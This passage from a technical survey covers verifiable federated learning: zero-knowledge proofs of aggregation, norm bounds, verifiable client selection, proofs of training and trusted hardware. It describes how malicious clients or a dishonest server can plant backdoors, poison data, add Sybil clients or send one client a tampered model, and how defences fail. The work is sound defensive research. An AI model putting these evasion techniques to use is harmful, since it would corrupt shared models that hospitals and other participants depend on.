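None of the six attacks plants a backdoor with a trigger. In label flipping, clients train on randomly changed labels. In the other five, they construct updates that harm the model in general, for example by shifting the average slightly (LIE) or by all copying one honest client (Mimic). The researchers chose these attacks because earlier work had found untargeted attacks harder to detect than targeted ones. They measured accuracy but not attack success rate. A client that trains on its ordinary data plus a few marked examples may produce an update that points in nearly the same direction as an honest one, and these experiments do not show whether the filter would catch it.

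### What the filter costs to prove

The Python prototype by Lesaignoux and colleagues generated and verified proofs within minutes and needed hundreds of megabytes of storage. They estimated the times for larger settings from the number of group operations. The last two columns show the overhead of having clients prove the lengths of their updates.

| Parameters | Clients | Server's proof | Verification | Length proof, per client | Verifying all length proofs |
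|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s | 16 s | 17 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s | 156 s | 168 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s | 16 s | 168 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s | 156 s | 1,682 s |

The server's times are rough estimates. Most of the operations they include grow in proportion to the number of parameters, yet the estimate for 100 clients rises by only about a third when the model is ten times as large.

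Verification time grows more regularly, in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of clients. For the ten institutions with 25 million parameters, verification would take about three and a half minutes, or about ten minutes with the length proofs. Each institution would also need about an hour to generate its length proof. These times are manageable for hospitals that train for days. For an 8-billion-parameter language model with four clients, verification alone would take more than seven hours per round.

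These proofs are longer than a SNARK because their largest parts grow with both the model size and the number of clients. The commitments on the bulletin board grow the same way. At 32 bytes per parameter, 100 clients training a million-parameter model publish 3.2 GB of commitments in total per round. Each client could use a single vector commitment if the server published the average direction $s$, and the hidden bits would be unnecessary if the server revealed which clients it rejected. Both options save work but reveal information about the clients.

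### Leaving the comparisons to several servers

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving comparisons by having at least two servers make them on disguised numbers. Each client splits its update into one part per server and encrypts the parts with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added and multiplied. The servers can decrypt anything only if all of them take part. The clients also multiply their encrypted updates by a random number $r$ that no single server knows.

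For Krum, the servers compute the squared distances between updates under encryption and then decrypt the results, which are $r^2$ times too large. Since every distance is multiplied by the same positive number, the order does not change, and the servers can sort the results as ordinary numbers. With $r = 7$, for example, squared distances of 4, 9 and 25 become 196, 441 and 1,225. A malicious client could tell a server its own update, which would let the server work out $r$, so the protocol also adds to each value a random amount too small to affect the order.

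The servers check each other's arithmetic against commitments that the clients publish. If a check fails, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round stops. The design supports rules that would take a great deal of computation to prove in zero knowledge, including Krum and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. Kasyap and colleagues report that it runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and 10 times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that also divide trust among servers.

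In PRoVeFL, the clients have to trust that at least one server is honest. If all the servers conspire, they can read the updates and return any model. The protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues uses a single server, and clients can detect a false result even if that server is dishonest. PRoVeFL's published commitments are also weaker than Pedersen commitments. Each has the form $g^u$, with a public $g$ and no random factor, so anyone can recover a 16-bit entry $u$ by trying all 65,536 possibilities. This exposes the clients' updates, though it does not help a server falsify the result.

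The second system called zkFL, by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), has a single server that may be malicious. The server adjusts each client's weight according to a detection step and proves the aggregation with a SNARK in every round. Unlike many robust rules, this one needs neither a clean dataset on the server nor an estimate of the number of attackers. The team designed the system for drones and airships and reports that it outperformed earlier methods whether or not clients had similar data. When a rule adjusts clients' weights, the proof has to cover how the server calculated them, which martFL's proof does not.

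### Clients that prove their updates are small

Clients can also prove facts about their own updates, as in RoFL, where each client proves that the norm of its update is below a bound $B$ and the server discards any update without a valid proof. The client that submitted +9.1 could not produce a valid proof under any reasonable bound. RoFL builds the proofs into secure aggregation, so the server does not see the individual updates.

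The simplest version limits each entry separately with a range proof. To limit the vector's length, the client must commit to the square of each entry and prove that the squares add up to less than $B^2$. This proof is not enough by itself, because the sum can wrap around. Modulo 101, for example, the squares of 3 and 10 are 9 and 100, which add up to 8, so a vector of length 10.4 would pass with a bound of 5. Lycklama and colleagues therefore also require a range proof for each entry.

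They compared two proof systems on an update with 8,192 entries. With Bulletproofs, which need no trusted setup, the client took 5.5 seconds to generate the proof and the server took 0.57 seconds to verify it. With Groth16, verification took only 0.01 seconds and the proof shrank from about 1 MB to 192 bytes, but the client needed ten minutes to generate it.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, replace the proofs for single entries with a statistical test. Once the client has committed to its update $u$, their system, RiseFL, draws $k$ random vectors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ whose entries follow the standard normal distribution. The client proves that

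$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} (a_t \cdot u)^2$$

is below a limit. Each term is $\|u\|^2$ on average, so the sum is close to $k\|u\|^2$ and reveals whether the update is too long. With $k = 1{,}000$, the client needs range proofs for about a thousand numbers, however large the model is.

The test is slightly lenient because the limit must be high enough that an honest client almost never fails by chance. According to the 2023 version of *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, with $k = 1{,}000$ an update of length $1.2B$ will very likely pass and one of length $1.4B$ will almost certainly fail. An attacker can then expect to do at most 1.24 times as much damage as under a strict bound, or 1.08 times as much with $k = 9{,}000$.

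The savings are large. The times below are for 100 clients and 100,000 parameters on a single processor thread. EIFFeL and ACORN are two other systems in which clients prove their updates are within bounds.

| System | Time per client | Server time | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
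| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

With a million parameters, RiseFL took 79 seconds per client and 22 minutes on the server, while the other three ran out of memory.

RoFL and RiseFL protect an honest server from dishonest clients, but they aren't designed to stop a server that falsifies the result. Still, a norm bound is easier for clients to check than a filter that compares updates, because each update passes or fails by itself. If the clients publish their proofs with their signed commitments, everyone can see which updates met the bound, multiply those commitments and check the sum. The server then has no filtering decision to falsify. However, every client would have to do the server's verification work and would learn which clients failed.

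In RiseFL, such a scheme would also depend on where the random vectors come from. An accomplice that knew them before committing to its update could choose an update of any length whose inner product with each of the 1,000 vectors is zero. In a model with a million parameters, it could still choose 999,000 of them freely.

### Which backdoors survive a norm bound

Lycklama and colleagues measured how well norm bounds stop backdoors. In most of their tests, the attacker picks a group of existing images for the model to misclassify, rather than adding a trigger to the input. Some groups are common in the clients' data, such as all images of the digit 7. Others are rare, such as 7s written with a bar through the stem, or aircraft in the colours of Southwest Airlines.

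A bound reliably stopped attackers that took part in only one round, because a single update was too weak to change the model without being multiplied by 30 or 100. This held for both common and rare images, and the bound also stopped three attack methods that adapt to it.

The results differed when one malicious client took part in every round. Without a bound, its backdoor for common images worked more than 95% of the time on digits and more than 80% on CIFAR-10. A suitable bound prevented this with hardly any loss of accuracy, because the honest clients kept correcting the model. But the backdoor for rare images still reached 50% success after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10, because honest clients have few rare images and so do little to correct errors on them.

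Adding a trigger, a small pattern of pixels, to the common images raised the backdoor's success under the bound by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. No honest client has images with that pattern, so honest training does not counteract the backdoor. In many of the tests, following the normal training procedure on poisoned data worked about as well for the attacker as constructing the update by hand.

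More malicious clients also weaken the protection. On digits, the backdoor for common images almost never worked with up to 6.6% malicious clients per round, but succeeded more than half the time with 26.7%. The protection also depends on the bound. On digits, a bound of 1.0 worked, but 10 was too loose. Since honest updates shrink as training progresses, Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting the bound at 1.5 times the median update length that clients report. The agreed procedure has to include the formula for the bound, because a server that could set the bound freely could let an accomplice's update through without breaking any rule.

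They conclude that norm bounds offer useful protection in practice, because the server picks phones at random from a huge pool and an attacker is unlikely to take part repeatedly. This reasoning does not apply to a dishonest server that selects its accomplice every time, or to a group of hospitals that all take part in every round. Zhu, Wu and colleagues also call norm bounds "not a silver bullet" because backdoors for rare inputs survive them. They point to defences that combine a bound with smoothing of the model's parameters, which can certify a limit on a backdoor's effect.

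## Fixing who took part and which model was released

A proof that the server combined the updates correctly covers only the updates on the list the server used. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together. The server can give nine of them a valid proof for the sum of all ten updates, and give the tenth a valid proof for a list on which an invented client replaces one of the hospitals. The tenth hospital then has a different model and no reason to suspect it. The hospitals need to see the same list, agree on a rule about who may be on it, and have a way to check that the model they run comes from the proved result.

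Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 13 systems for verifiable federated learning, describe a training run as a record that can grow but never change. It begins with a setup entry, which contains the public parameters, the agreed procedure and the starting model (or a commitment to it). Each round then adds five items:

- an identifier for the round
- the submissions, each with the client's number, its update or a commitment to it, and details such as weights and signatures
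- the admitted set, meaning the clients whose submissions count under the agreed rule
- the result of the aggregation and the weights behind it
- the round's final model, or a commitment to it

Each proof must refer to the agreed procedure, the previous model and the round identifier, so that nobody can reuse it in another round or training run.

Most designs cover only part of this record. Ten of the 13 systems show that the server aggregated correctly. Only two show that it admitted the right clients, three prevent it from giving different clients different results, and one protects against the reuse of old submissions. Rizzini and colleagues rate these three neglected checks as much easier to build than the proof of aggregation.

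*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) describes the most complete system. Every task in the training run produces a signed record, which an auditor can later use to determine whether the server dropped a contribution. For a small language model with four clients, recording the admitted set took about 1.5 seconds per round and fixing the result took 2.9 seconds, while the aggregation took 5 seconds. But the design needs a kind of protected environment that ordinary processors do not yet offer.

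### A public list with a closing time

Clients need to keep the record where the server cannot alter it. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume a bulletin board and suggest using a blockchain for it. Hospitals that know each other could use a shared broadcast channel instead. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a related use of public logs, in which devices upload data only after checking that a log lists both the software that manages the decryption keys and the policy for processing the data.

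In the protocol of Lesaignoux and colleagues, each verifier compiles the list of inputs itself by collecting every validly signed commitment for the round from the board. It then checks the server's proof against that list. If the server has omitted or added a client, its proof is for a different list and fails.

This works only if all verifiers collect the same list, so the round needs a closing time that the server cannot move. On a blockchain, the rule could be that every submission up to block 5,000 counts. A server that controlled the closing time could wait for its accomplices to submit and then close the round to shut out particular clients. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume such a rule but do not specify its design.

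Each client's signature should cover a hash of the model the client started from, as well as the round number. Otherwise the server could combine updates computed from different starting models.

The full list can be too long for a phone to download. A Merkle tree hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This lets a phone check that its own commitment is on the list without downloading the whole list. With 1,024 entries, the check takes ten hashes (320 bytes). It does not show that the list is complete, so somebody still has to read all of it. If the board stores only the final hash, the clients also have to make sure that the entries remain available.

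Ordinary signatures reveal who took part in each round. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that the signer is a member of the group but not which one. One version exposes anyone who signs twice in the same round. *VeilFL* (2026) also uses a pseudonym tied to the round, and its two servers group the submissions by pseudonym after submissions close. But anonymity makes fake members harder to notice, so the server should not issue the keys.

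### Dropouts and omissions

A phone's update may be missing because the phone lost its connection or because the server ignored the update, so Zhu and colleagues have to relax FOVA's guarantee if clients may drop out. A protocol that tolerates dropouts can still guarantee that the total is correct for the clients the server reports as present.

The security definition in *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a secure aggregation protocol for phones, explicitly allows a malicious server to choose whose updates to include, provided it leaves out no more than a fixed share $\delta$ of the selected clients. A small random group of clients helps the server remove the masks. Its members sign the list of online clients, and they stop if the list is too short or if fewer than two thirds of them have signed the same one. The server therefore cannot use two lists in one round, but the group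 must trust the server about who is offline.

Leaving out honest clients increases the accomplices' share by a factor of at most $1/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta = 20\%$, one accomplice among 100 clients goes from 1% to 1.25% of the participants, which hardly matters, but 40 accomplices go from 40% to 50%, the most that the filter of Lesaignoux and colleagues tolerates. The server can also choose which clients to leave out, such as the few whose rare images would correct a backdoor.

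A bulletin board makes many omissions visible. If a client posted its signed commitment before the closing time and the proof leaves it out, everyone can see that the server broke the rules. If nothing is on the board, the client counts as a dropout. This works only if clients can reach the board without going through the server, which relays all messages between clients in many protocols for phones.

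A posted commitment does not prove that the client sent its update to the server, so a dishonest client could withhold the update and blame the server for the failed round. Clients could settle such disputes by also posting their encrypted updates, but this would require much more data. A rule that requires less data would let the server exclude a limited number of clients per round if it names them publicly. A hospital that is repeatedly excluded can then complain to the other clients.

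### Random selection that clients can check

A server that selects the participants can fill the list with its accomplices, and the list will still be complete and correctly signed. A small group, such as ten hospitals, can avoid this by having every member take part in every round. For large populations of phones, *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lets the clients select themselves at random.

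Lotto uses verifiable random functions. With such a function, a client computes a random-looking number from its secret key and a public input, together with a proof that anyone can check against its public key. Each key and input allow only one valid number, so the client cannot try again for a better one. A round works as follows:

1. The server announces the round number $r$, the size $n$ of the population and the number $s$ of participants it needs.
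2. Each client applies the function to $r$ and scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. It volunteers if the result is below $1.3\,s/n$. The extra 30% makes it very likely that at least $s$ clients volunteer.
3. The server picks $s$ of the volunteers and sends all of them the list, with everyone's numbers and proofs.
4. Each participant checks that it is on the list itself, that the list has $s$ entries, and that every number is valid and below the limit. It also rejects any $n$ smaller than an agreed minimum, because a small $n$ would raise the limit and let more accomplices in.
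5. The participants sign the list and check each other's signatures, so that they all know they have the same one.

Jiang and colleagues give an example with 200,000 clients, 1,000 of whom collude with the server, and 200 participants per round. A server that selects freely can fill all 200 places with accomplices. With Lotto, an average of 1.3 accomplices volunteer per round. The server can keep all of them by dropping only honest volunteers, but the probability that accomplices make up more than 5% of the participants is about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Lotto lengthened each round by less than 10%.

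Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to protect the privacy of updates, and preventing a dishonest majority is enough for that. A backdoor may need only one accomplice, and in this example at least one qualifies in 73% of rounds ($1 - 0.9987^{1000}$). Any particular accomplice qualifies only about once in 770 rounds, but different accomplices can submit the same backdoor. Random selection therefore must be combined with a limit on each update.

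The server could also cheat by choosing the round number $r$. In Lotto's description, clients check only that nobody has used $r$ before. Colluding clients know their own keys, so they can work out in advance which values of $r$ would select them. About one value in 7.7 million selects more than ten of the 1,000 accomplices, and a server with enough computing time could search for one and announce it. Clients can prevent this by accepting only consecutive round numbers, provided that the server cannot keep abandoning rounds until it reaches a number that selects enough accomplices.

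A safer input is a random number that nobody can predict. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) takes this number from a blockchain. The paper also describes an attack on simpler schemes that select clients by public key and round number. Colluding clients wait until everyone else has registered, then try different keys until the selection suits them. In Lotto, the authority that registers clients generates their keys, so clients cannot choose them.

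Lotto also depends on that authority to keep out fake clients, because its random selection only holds the share of accomplices among the participants close to their share of the population. If the server registers 200,000 fake clients alongside the 200,000 in the example, an honest random selection gives it about half the places. Jiang and colleagues argue that registering so many identities would be too expensive, because registration usually requires a unique identifier that the authority can verify. In Hong Kong, for instance, people need an identity card to apply for a personal certificate from the post office. This argument fails if an app can register itself, or if the company that runs the server also runs the registration.

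### What fake clients can do to an average

Suppose the honest clients hold $n$ examples and propose an average change of $\bar{u}$. The server adds Sybil clients that claim $m$ examples and all submit the change $v$. The correct weighted average is then

$$\frac{n\bar{u} + m v}{n + m}$$

To reach a target $\tau$, the server solves for $v$:

$$v = \tau + \frac{n}{m}(\tau - \bar{u})$$

In the earlier example, three clients with 1,000 examples between them propose an average change of 0.14, and the server wants 1.00. If each Sybil client claims 100 examples, the required changes are:

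| Sybil clients | Change that each submits |
|---|---|
| 1 | +9.60 |
| 10 | +1.86 |
| 90 | +1.10 |

The more fake (Sybil) clients there are, the less each one has to exaggerate. A limit on the size of updates slows the server but does not stop it. If no client may submit more than 0.5, the server cannot reach 1.00 in one round, but with 26 fake clients it can reach 0.40, because (140 + 2,600 × 0.5)/3,600 = 0.40, and it can repeat the attack in the next round.

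Rules that compare updates can fail completely once the Sybil clients outnumber the honest ones. The Sybil clients then determine the median, and Lesaignoux and colleagues' filter may reject the honest clients instead.

None of the 13 systems that Rizzini and colleagues surveyed fully solves the problem. They conclude that clients need some outside basis for trust, such as deposits, quotas, verified identities or an agreement between the organisations. Hospitals can list the public keys in their contract and require everyone's consent to add another. Phone users mostly have to trust whoever checks the devices, who may be the server's operator.

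### Different models for different clients

A server can also cheat before a round of training begins, by sending clients different models. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) uses this to get around secure aggregation. Many networks contain layers that output zero whenever their input is zero or negative. The server sends the target client the genuine model and sends everyone else a model whose parameters keep these layers permanently at zero. Training cannot change such a model, so the other clients' updates are all zeros, and the sum of all the updates is the target's update.

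The attack works without accomplices and with any number of participants. The server adds up the updates correctly, so a proof of the sum would be valid.

The same freedom would allow a backdoor aimed at one client. The server could send nine hospitals the honest model and the tenth a version with a trigger. The nine would find nothing by testing their models or comparing them with each other, so the server would risk discovery only by the tenth. A client that calculates each new model itself from a verified sum is safe between rounds, but one that joins late or misses a round has to get a complete model from someone else. As Pasquini and colleagues point out, verifying the sum is meaningless if the server alone updates the parameters.

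A tampered model can also spread if clients send back whole models instead of only the changes they made. If a hospital receives the honest model plus a hidden change $b$, its trained model will still contain much of $b$, and the hospital will sign it in good faith. If the hospital has a tenth of the weight in the average, its model contributes up to $b/10$.

Ma and colleagues describe a remedy that costs Flamingo practically nothing. Each pair of clients generates its cancelling masks by feeding a shared secret seed $h$ into a generator $G$. The remedy is to append a hash $H$ of the received model to the seed. If one client received model $M$ and the other $M'$, their masks leave

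$$G(h \,\|\, H(M)) - G(h \,\|\, H(M'))$$

in the sum. This is zero if the models are the same. Otherwise it looks like random noise, and the server learns nothing useful from the sum.

This protects privacy better than it protects against backdoors. The masks still cancel if every client receives the same tampered model, and they can't reveal tampering with the final release because clients send no masked updates after it. A server can also target one client during training by sending it a tampered model and then reporting that client as offline. The server can remove a missing client's masks, so it still gets a correct sum from the rest.

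Clients can close these gaps by comparing the hash of each model they receive with the one on the bulletin board. This takes 32 bytes per round, and it works for the last model as well as the first. The board must also show everyone the same entries. If a single company runs it, clients should use another channel to check that they all see the same latest hash.

### From the starting model to the file

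The hashes for the separate rounds have to form a chain. Let $R_0$ be a hash of the setup entry, including the procedure, the registered keys and the hash of the starting model $w_0$. After round $t$, the board adds

$$R_t = H\big(R_{t-1},\ t,\ L_t,\ H(w_t)\big)$$

where $L_t$ is a hash of the round's final list of submissions. Changing any earlier entry changes every later value, so clients that agree on the last value agree on the whole history.

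The chain shows that the history is fixed, while the proofs show that it follows the rules. A client that wants to trust a file on its own computer has to check both:

1. The starting model has the hash in the setup entry, and the clients know where it came from.
2. Each round has a valid proof whose statement contains the hash of the old model, the complete list of submissions and the hash of the new model.
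3. The new model in each proof is the old model in the next. Otherwise the server could prove round 7 for one model and round 8 for another.
4. Every change after the last round is on the record, and the client can repeat it or verify a proof of it.
5. The file has the hash at the end of the chain.

Projects can easily overlook changes made after the last round. Developers often store the finished model's parameters at lower precision to make the model smaller and faster. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 2.14 becomes 2.140625. The converted file has a new hash even if the model behaves almost exactly as before, so a client cannot tell a harmless conversion from a malicious change by comparing hashes. The server should therefore publish the unconverted model and the exact version and settings of the conversion program, so that clients can run the conversion themselves and compare the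 result. If the program uses sample data to choose how to round, the server has to publish that data too.

Fine-tuning before release is riskier, because Zhu, Dai and colleagues planted their advertising backdoor at this step. If the project needs fine-tuning, for instance to adapt a medical model to a certain style of answer, the clients should agree on the data and settings beforehand. They can then repeat the fine-tuning or ask for a proof of it.

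The last hash should also cover everything else that affects the output, such as the program that prepares the inputs and any standing instructions to a language model. A program that prepares chest scans could itself look for the bright square and replace any scan containing it with a healthy one, and the model's parameters would still match the record. If the hospital sends its scans to a copy of the model on the server, the hospital has no file to hash, and the chain cannot show which model produced the answer.

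## Extending the proof to training, and protected hardware as an alternative

A proof of aggregation does not cover how the clients produced their signed updates, or any training by the server, such as preparing the starting model or fine-tuning the finished one. A proof of training covers both by showing that a model or update came from running the agreed training program on data the trainer committed to beforehand.

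### One training step as a list of conditions

Take a model with a single parameter $w$ that predicts $\max(0, wx)$ from an input $x$. The function $\max(0, z)$, called ReLU, is common in neural networks. Let $w = 2$, $x = 3$ and the correct answer be 5. The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, and the step size is 0.01.

The forward pass computes $z = wx = 6$ and so predicts 6. The backward pass works out how the error changes with $w$. The prediction is 1 too high and $z$ is positive, so the gradient is $1 \times 3 = 3$. (For a negative $z$ it would be zero.) The parameter then moves from 2 to $2 - 0.01 \times 3 = 1.97$. To prove this step, the trainer has to show that

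- the example belongs to the committed dataset, and the agreed rule selects it for this step
- $z$ is the product of $x$ and the parameter in the previous model
- the prediction is $z$ if $z$ is positive, and 0 otherwise
- the gradient follows from the prediction, the correct answer and the sign of $z$
- the new parameter is the old one minus 0.01 times the gradient

In a real network, $X$, $W$ and $Y$ are large matrices with $Y = XW$. If $G_Y$ is the gradient for $Y$, the backward pass computes $G_W = X^\top G_Y$ for the parameters and $G_X = G_Y W^\top$ for the previous layer. A full training step therefore needs about three times as many matrix products as the forward pass alone, and the witness has to include every intermediate value.

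### Checking matrix products and curved functions

Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and most recent systems check such sums with the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the prover has committed to four numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and claims that they add up to 17. It treats them as the values of a polynomial $f(x_1, x_2)$ at the four points where both variables are 0 or 1:

$$f(0,0) = 3, \quad f(0,1) = 5, \quad f(1,0) = 2, \quad f(1,1) = 7$$

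1. The prover adds up over $x_2$ and sends the result, $g_1(x_1) = 8 + x_1$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = 8 + 9 = 17$.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $x_1$, say 4. The remaining claim is that $f(4, 0) + f(4, 1) = g_1(4) = 12$.
3. The prover sends $g_2(x_2) = f(4, x_2) = -1 + 14x_2$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0) + g_2(1) = -1 + 13 = 12$ and picks a random value for $x_2$, say 6.
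4. The prover opens its commitment at this one point and shows that $f(4, 6) = g_2(6) = 83$.

A prover that claimed 18 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a random $x_1$ almost certainly exposes the difference when the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The verifier can first combine all the entries of a matrix product with random weights, so one sumcheck covers the whole product.

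Functions such as ReLU are not sums or products. *zkDL* handles ReLU with a dedicated proof that covers both the function and its backward pass, as Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, explain. Other systems use a public table of all valid pairs of input and output, and prove that every pair in the computation comes from the table. If the pairs, encoded as numbers, are $s_i$, the table entries are $t_j$, and entry $j$ occurs $m_j$ times, then for a random $\beta$

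$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\beta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\beta + t_j}$$

With the table (1, 2, 5) and the values 2, 5 and 2, both sides equal $\frac{2}{\beta+2} + \frac{1}{\beta+5}$. A false value of 3 would add $\frac{1}{\beta+3}$ to the left side, which no table entry could match.

### Kaizen

Training takes thousands of steps, so a separate proof for each one is not enough. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that solves this with recursion. The trainer commits to the model after every step and proves the step layer by layer with a chain of sumchecks. Each new proof also confirms that the previous one was valid, so the latest proof covers the whole run so far. The trainer does not have to decide in advance how long to train.

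In tests, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step for a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 16 images per step. This was 43 times faster than with a general-purpose recursive proof. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to verify, however many steps it covered. *zkLLMPoT* gives Kaizen's proving time as about 15 minutes.

In the DABS experiments, each client had 500 images. One pass over them in batches of 16 takes 32 steps, so a client using Kaizen would need almost 12 hours per round, and more than three weeks for 50 rounds.

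*zkDL* avoids the chain by proving many training steps in parallel. This is possible because the trainer knows every intermediate model once training ends, and can check that each step starts from the model where the previous one ended. The abstract of the first version, posted by IACR (2023), the cryptographers' association, gives figures of less than a minute and 20 kB per step for a network with 200 million parameters. The revised abstract mentions only "million-size networks", so the earlier figures are a weak basis for planning.

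### Small adapters on large models

The largest models in this research are language models, and the trainer changes only a small part of each. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a matrix $W$ of the original model stays fixed while the client trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

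*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved complete LoRA steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on a single A100 graphics card with 80 GB of memory. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the adapter update. Each step used one training example. Computing commitments took the trainer 156–554 seconds, in addition to the proving time.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured the same system again under its later name, VeriLoRA. Wang worked on both papers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 38 seconds with an input of 64 tokens (words or word fragments), 76 seconds with 512 and 253 seconds with 2,048.

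In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report much shorter times for 2,048 tokens and fold the proofs of all steps into one. But according to Xia and colleagues, they do not give the size of the underlying model. This makes their times hard to compare.

| System | Model | Proving one step | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters, all trained | 22 min | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.1 s for the whole run |
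| zkLoRA, original test | Adapter on 3–13 billion | 122–249 s, plus commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s per step |
| zkLoRA, 2026 test | Adapter on 7 billion | 38–253 s | Not given | 12–40 s per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Adapter, model size not given | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB for the whole run | Under 0.2 s for the whole run |

Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 5,000 to 11,000 times that of an ordinary step. The upper figure implies that an ordinary step with 2,048 tokens takes about 23 milliseconds, but an A100 takes longer than that on the forward pass alone, even at its theoretical top speed. They also cite a figure of about 1,000 times from the original paper, which is more plausible.

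### An estimate for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals train an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, every hospital trains once on each of 200 notes, one 512-token note per step. Based on the times from 2026, proving each step takes 76 seconds, so each hospital needs a little over four hours to prove a round of training that would take less than a minute on the same graphics card. Proving 20 rounds would take each hospital about three and a half days.

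Verification takes longer than proving, because each hospital has to check the other nine. At 18 seconds per step, this takes almost nine hours per round. At the 2.2 seconds the original paper reports for this model, it would take just over one hour. The hospitals could divide the checking if they trust each other to do it, or fold each client's proofs into one, as Akgül and colleagues do.

The adapter makes checking the server much easier. If the hospitals adapt two matrices in each of 32 layers, the update has 4.2 million parameters instead of 7 billion. At the hashing speed that Qin and colleagues measured, computing its homomorphic hash would take about ten minutes instead of 12 days. The proof of training does not shrink nearly as much, because the forward and backward passes still run through the whole fixed model. For 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, the proof does not fit on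 a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so a phone could not produce it.

A proof is more practical for training that happens only once. If the server fine-tunes the finished adapter for 1,000 steps of 2,048 tokens each, it needs about three days to prove that it did so on the agreed data. The clients could instead check the fine-tuning by repeating it, but only if they may see the data and their hardware rounds numbers exactly as the server's does.

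Proof systems avoid that rounding problem by using whole numbers throughout, so the released model has to be the whole-number version. In tests by Akgül and colleagues, this and other approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

The proof software also needs checking. Xia and colleagues found that a revised copy of *zkLLM*, a system that proves a language model's forward pass, still accepted a proof after someone had changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

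### What a client's proof of training adds

A client that has to prove its training cannot write an update by hand or multiply an honest one. It also cannot claim more examples than it committed to, or take credit for work it has not done. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the purpose of such proofs as ensuring that the update comes from the prescribed model and training procedure. Their own protocol proves something simpler, which is how similar a client's model is to a benchmark that the server trained. They assume the server is trustworthy, but a dishonest server could choose a benchmark that favours clients colluding with it.

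The proof does not show that the training data is clean. An accomplice can add a bright square to half of its chest scans, label them all healthy, commit to the altered data and train exactly as agreed, and its proof will still be valid. Rizzini and colleagues make the same point about poisoned samples that a client has validly committed to. The RoFL experiments suggest that forcing attackers to follow the normal training procedure may not hinder them much. A server that runs fake clients can likewise invent data for them and compute the proofs.

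The commitment to the data still has some value because it stops a client from switching datasets between rounds. If the project later suspects a backdoor, it can also require the client to open the commitment. Akgül and colleagues also commit to the source and licence of each dataset and prove that training respected agreed quotas. This would let a project limit how much any one source contributes, but someone still has to judge whether the source is honest.

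Some systems prove only the outcome of training. In *VerifBFL*, covered in the survey by Rizzini and colleagues, each client proves that its model reaches a certain accuracy, which took 82 seconds for a small digit-recognition network. In *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer first commits to a language model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's error on them. The parts of this computation that the team measured took 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens. The proving time does not depend on how long the training took. But error on ordinary texts, like clean accuracy, does not reveal a backdoor.

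### Running the server's program in protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that the machine's owner and operating system are not supposed to be able to read or change. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. The processor also contains a secret signing key, with a certificate from its manufacturer, and can use it to sign a statement about the program. This statement is the attestation. In the notation of Rizzini and colleagues, slightly simplified, it has the form

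$$m = H(\text{code}, \text{settings}, \text{initial state}), \qquad q = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(m, \text{nonce}, \text{data})$$

The hash $m$ identifies the program. The nonce, a fresh random number from the client, prevents the server from reusing an old attestation. The last field can hold any other data, such as the program's public key.

A federated round could then go as follows:

1. The developers publish the aggregation program. The clients, or experts they trust, read it and compute its hash.
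2. The server starts the program in the protected area.
3. Each client sends a nonce and receives an attestation. It checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client encrypts its update with the program's public key and sends it.
5. The program combines the updates and signs the hash of the new model together with the list of updates it used.

The clients don't need a SNARK, because they trust the processor to have run the program they read. The program can also use the median, Krum or any other aggregation rule without anyone having to turn the rule into a circuit. The clients still need a public record of who took part and which model the program produced, because the server controls the network connection.

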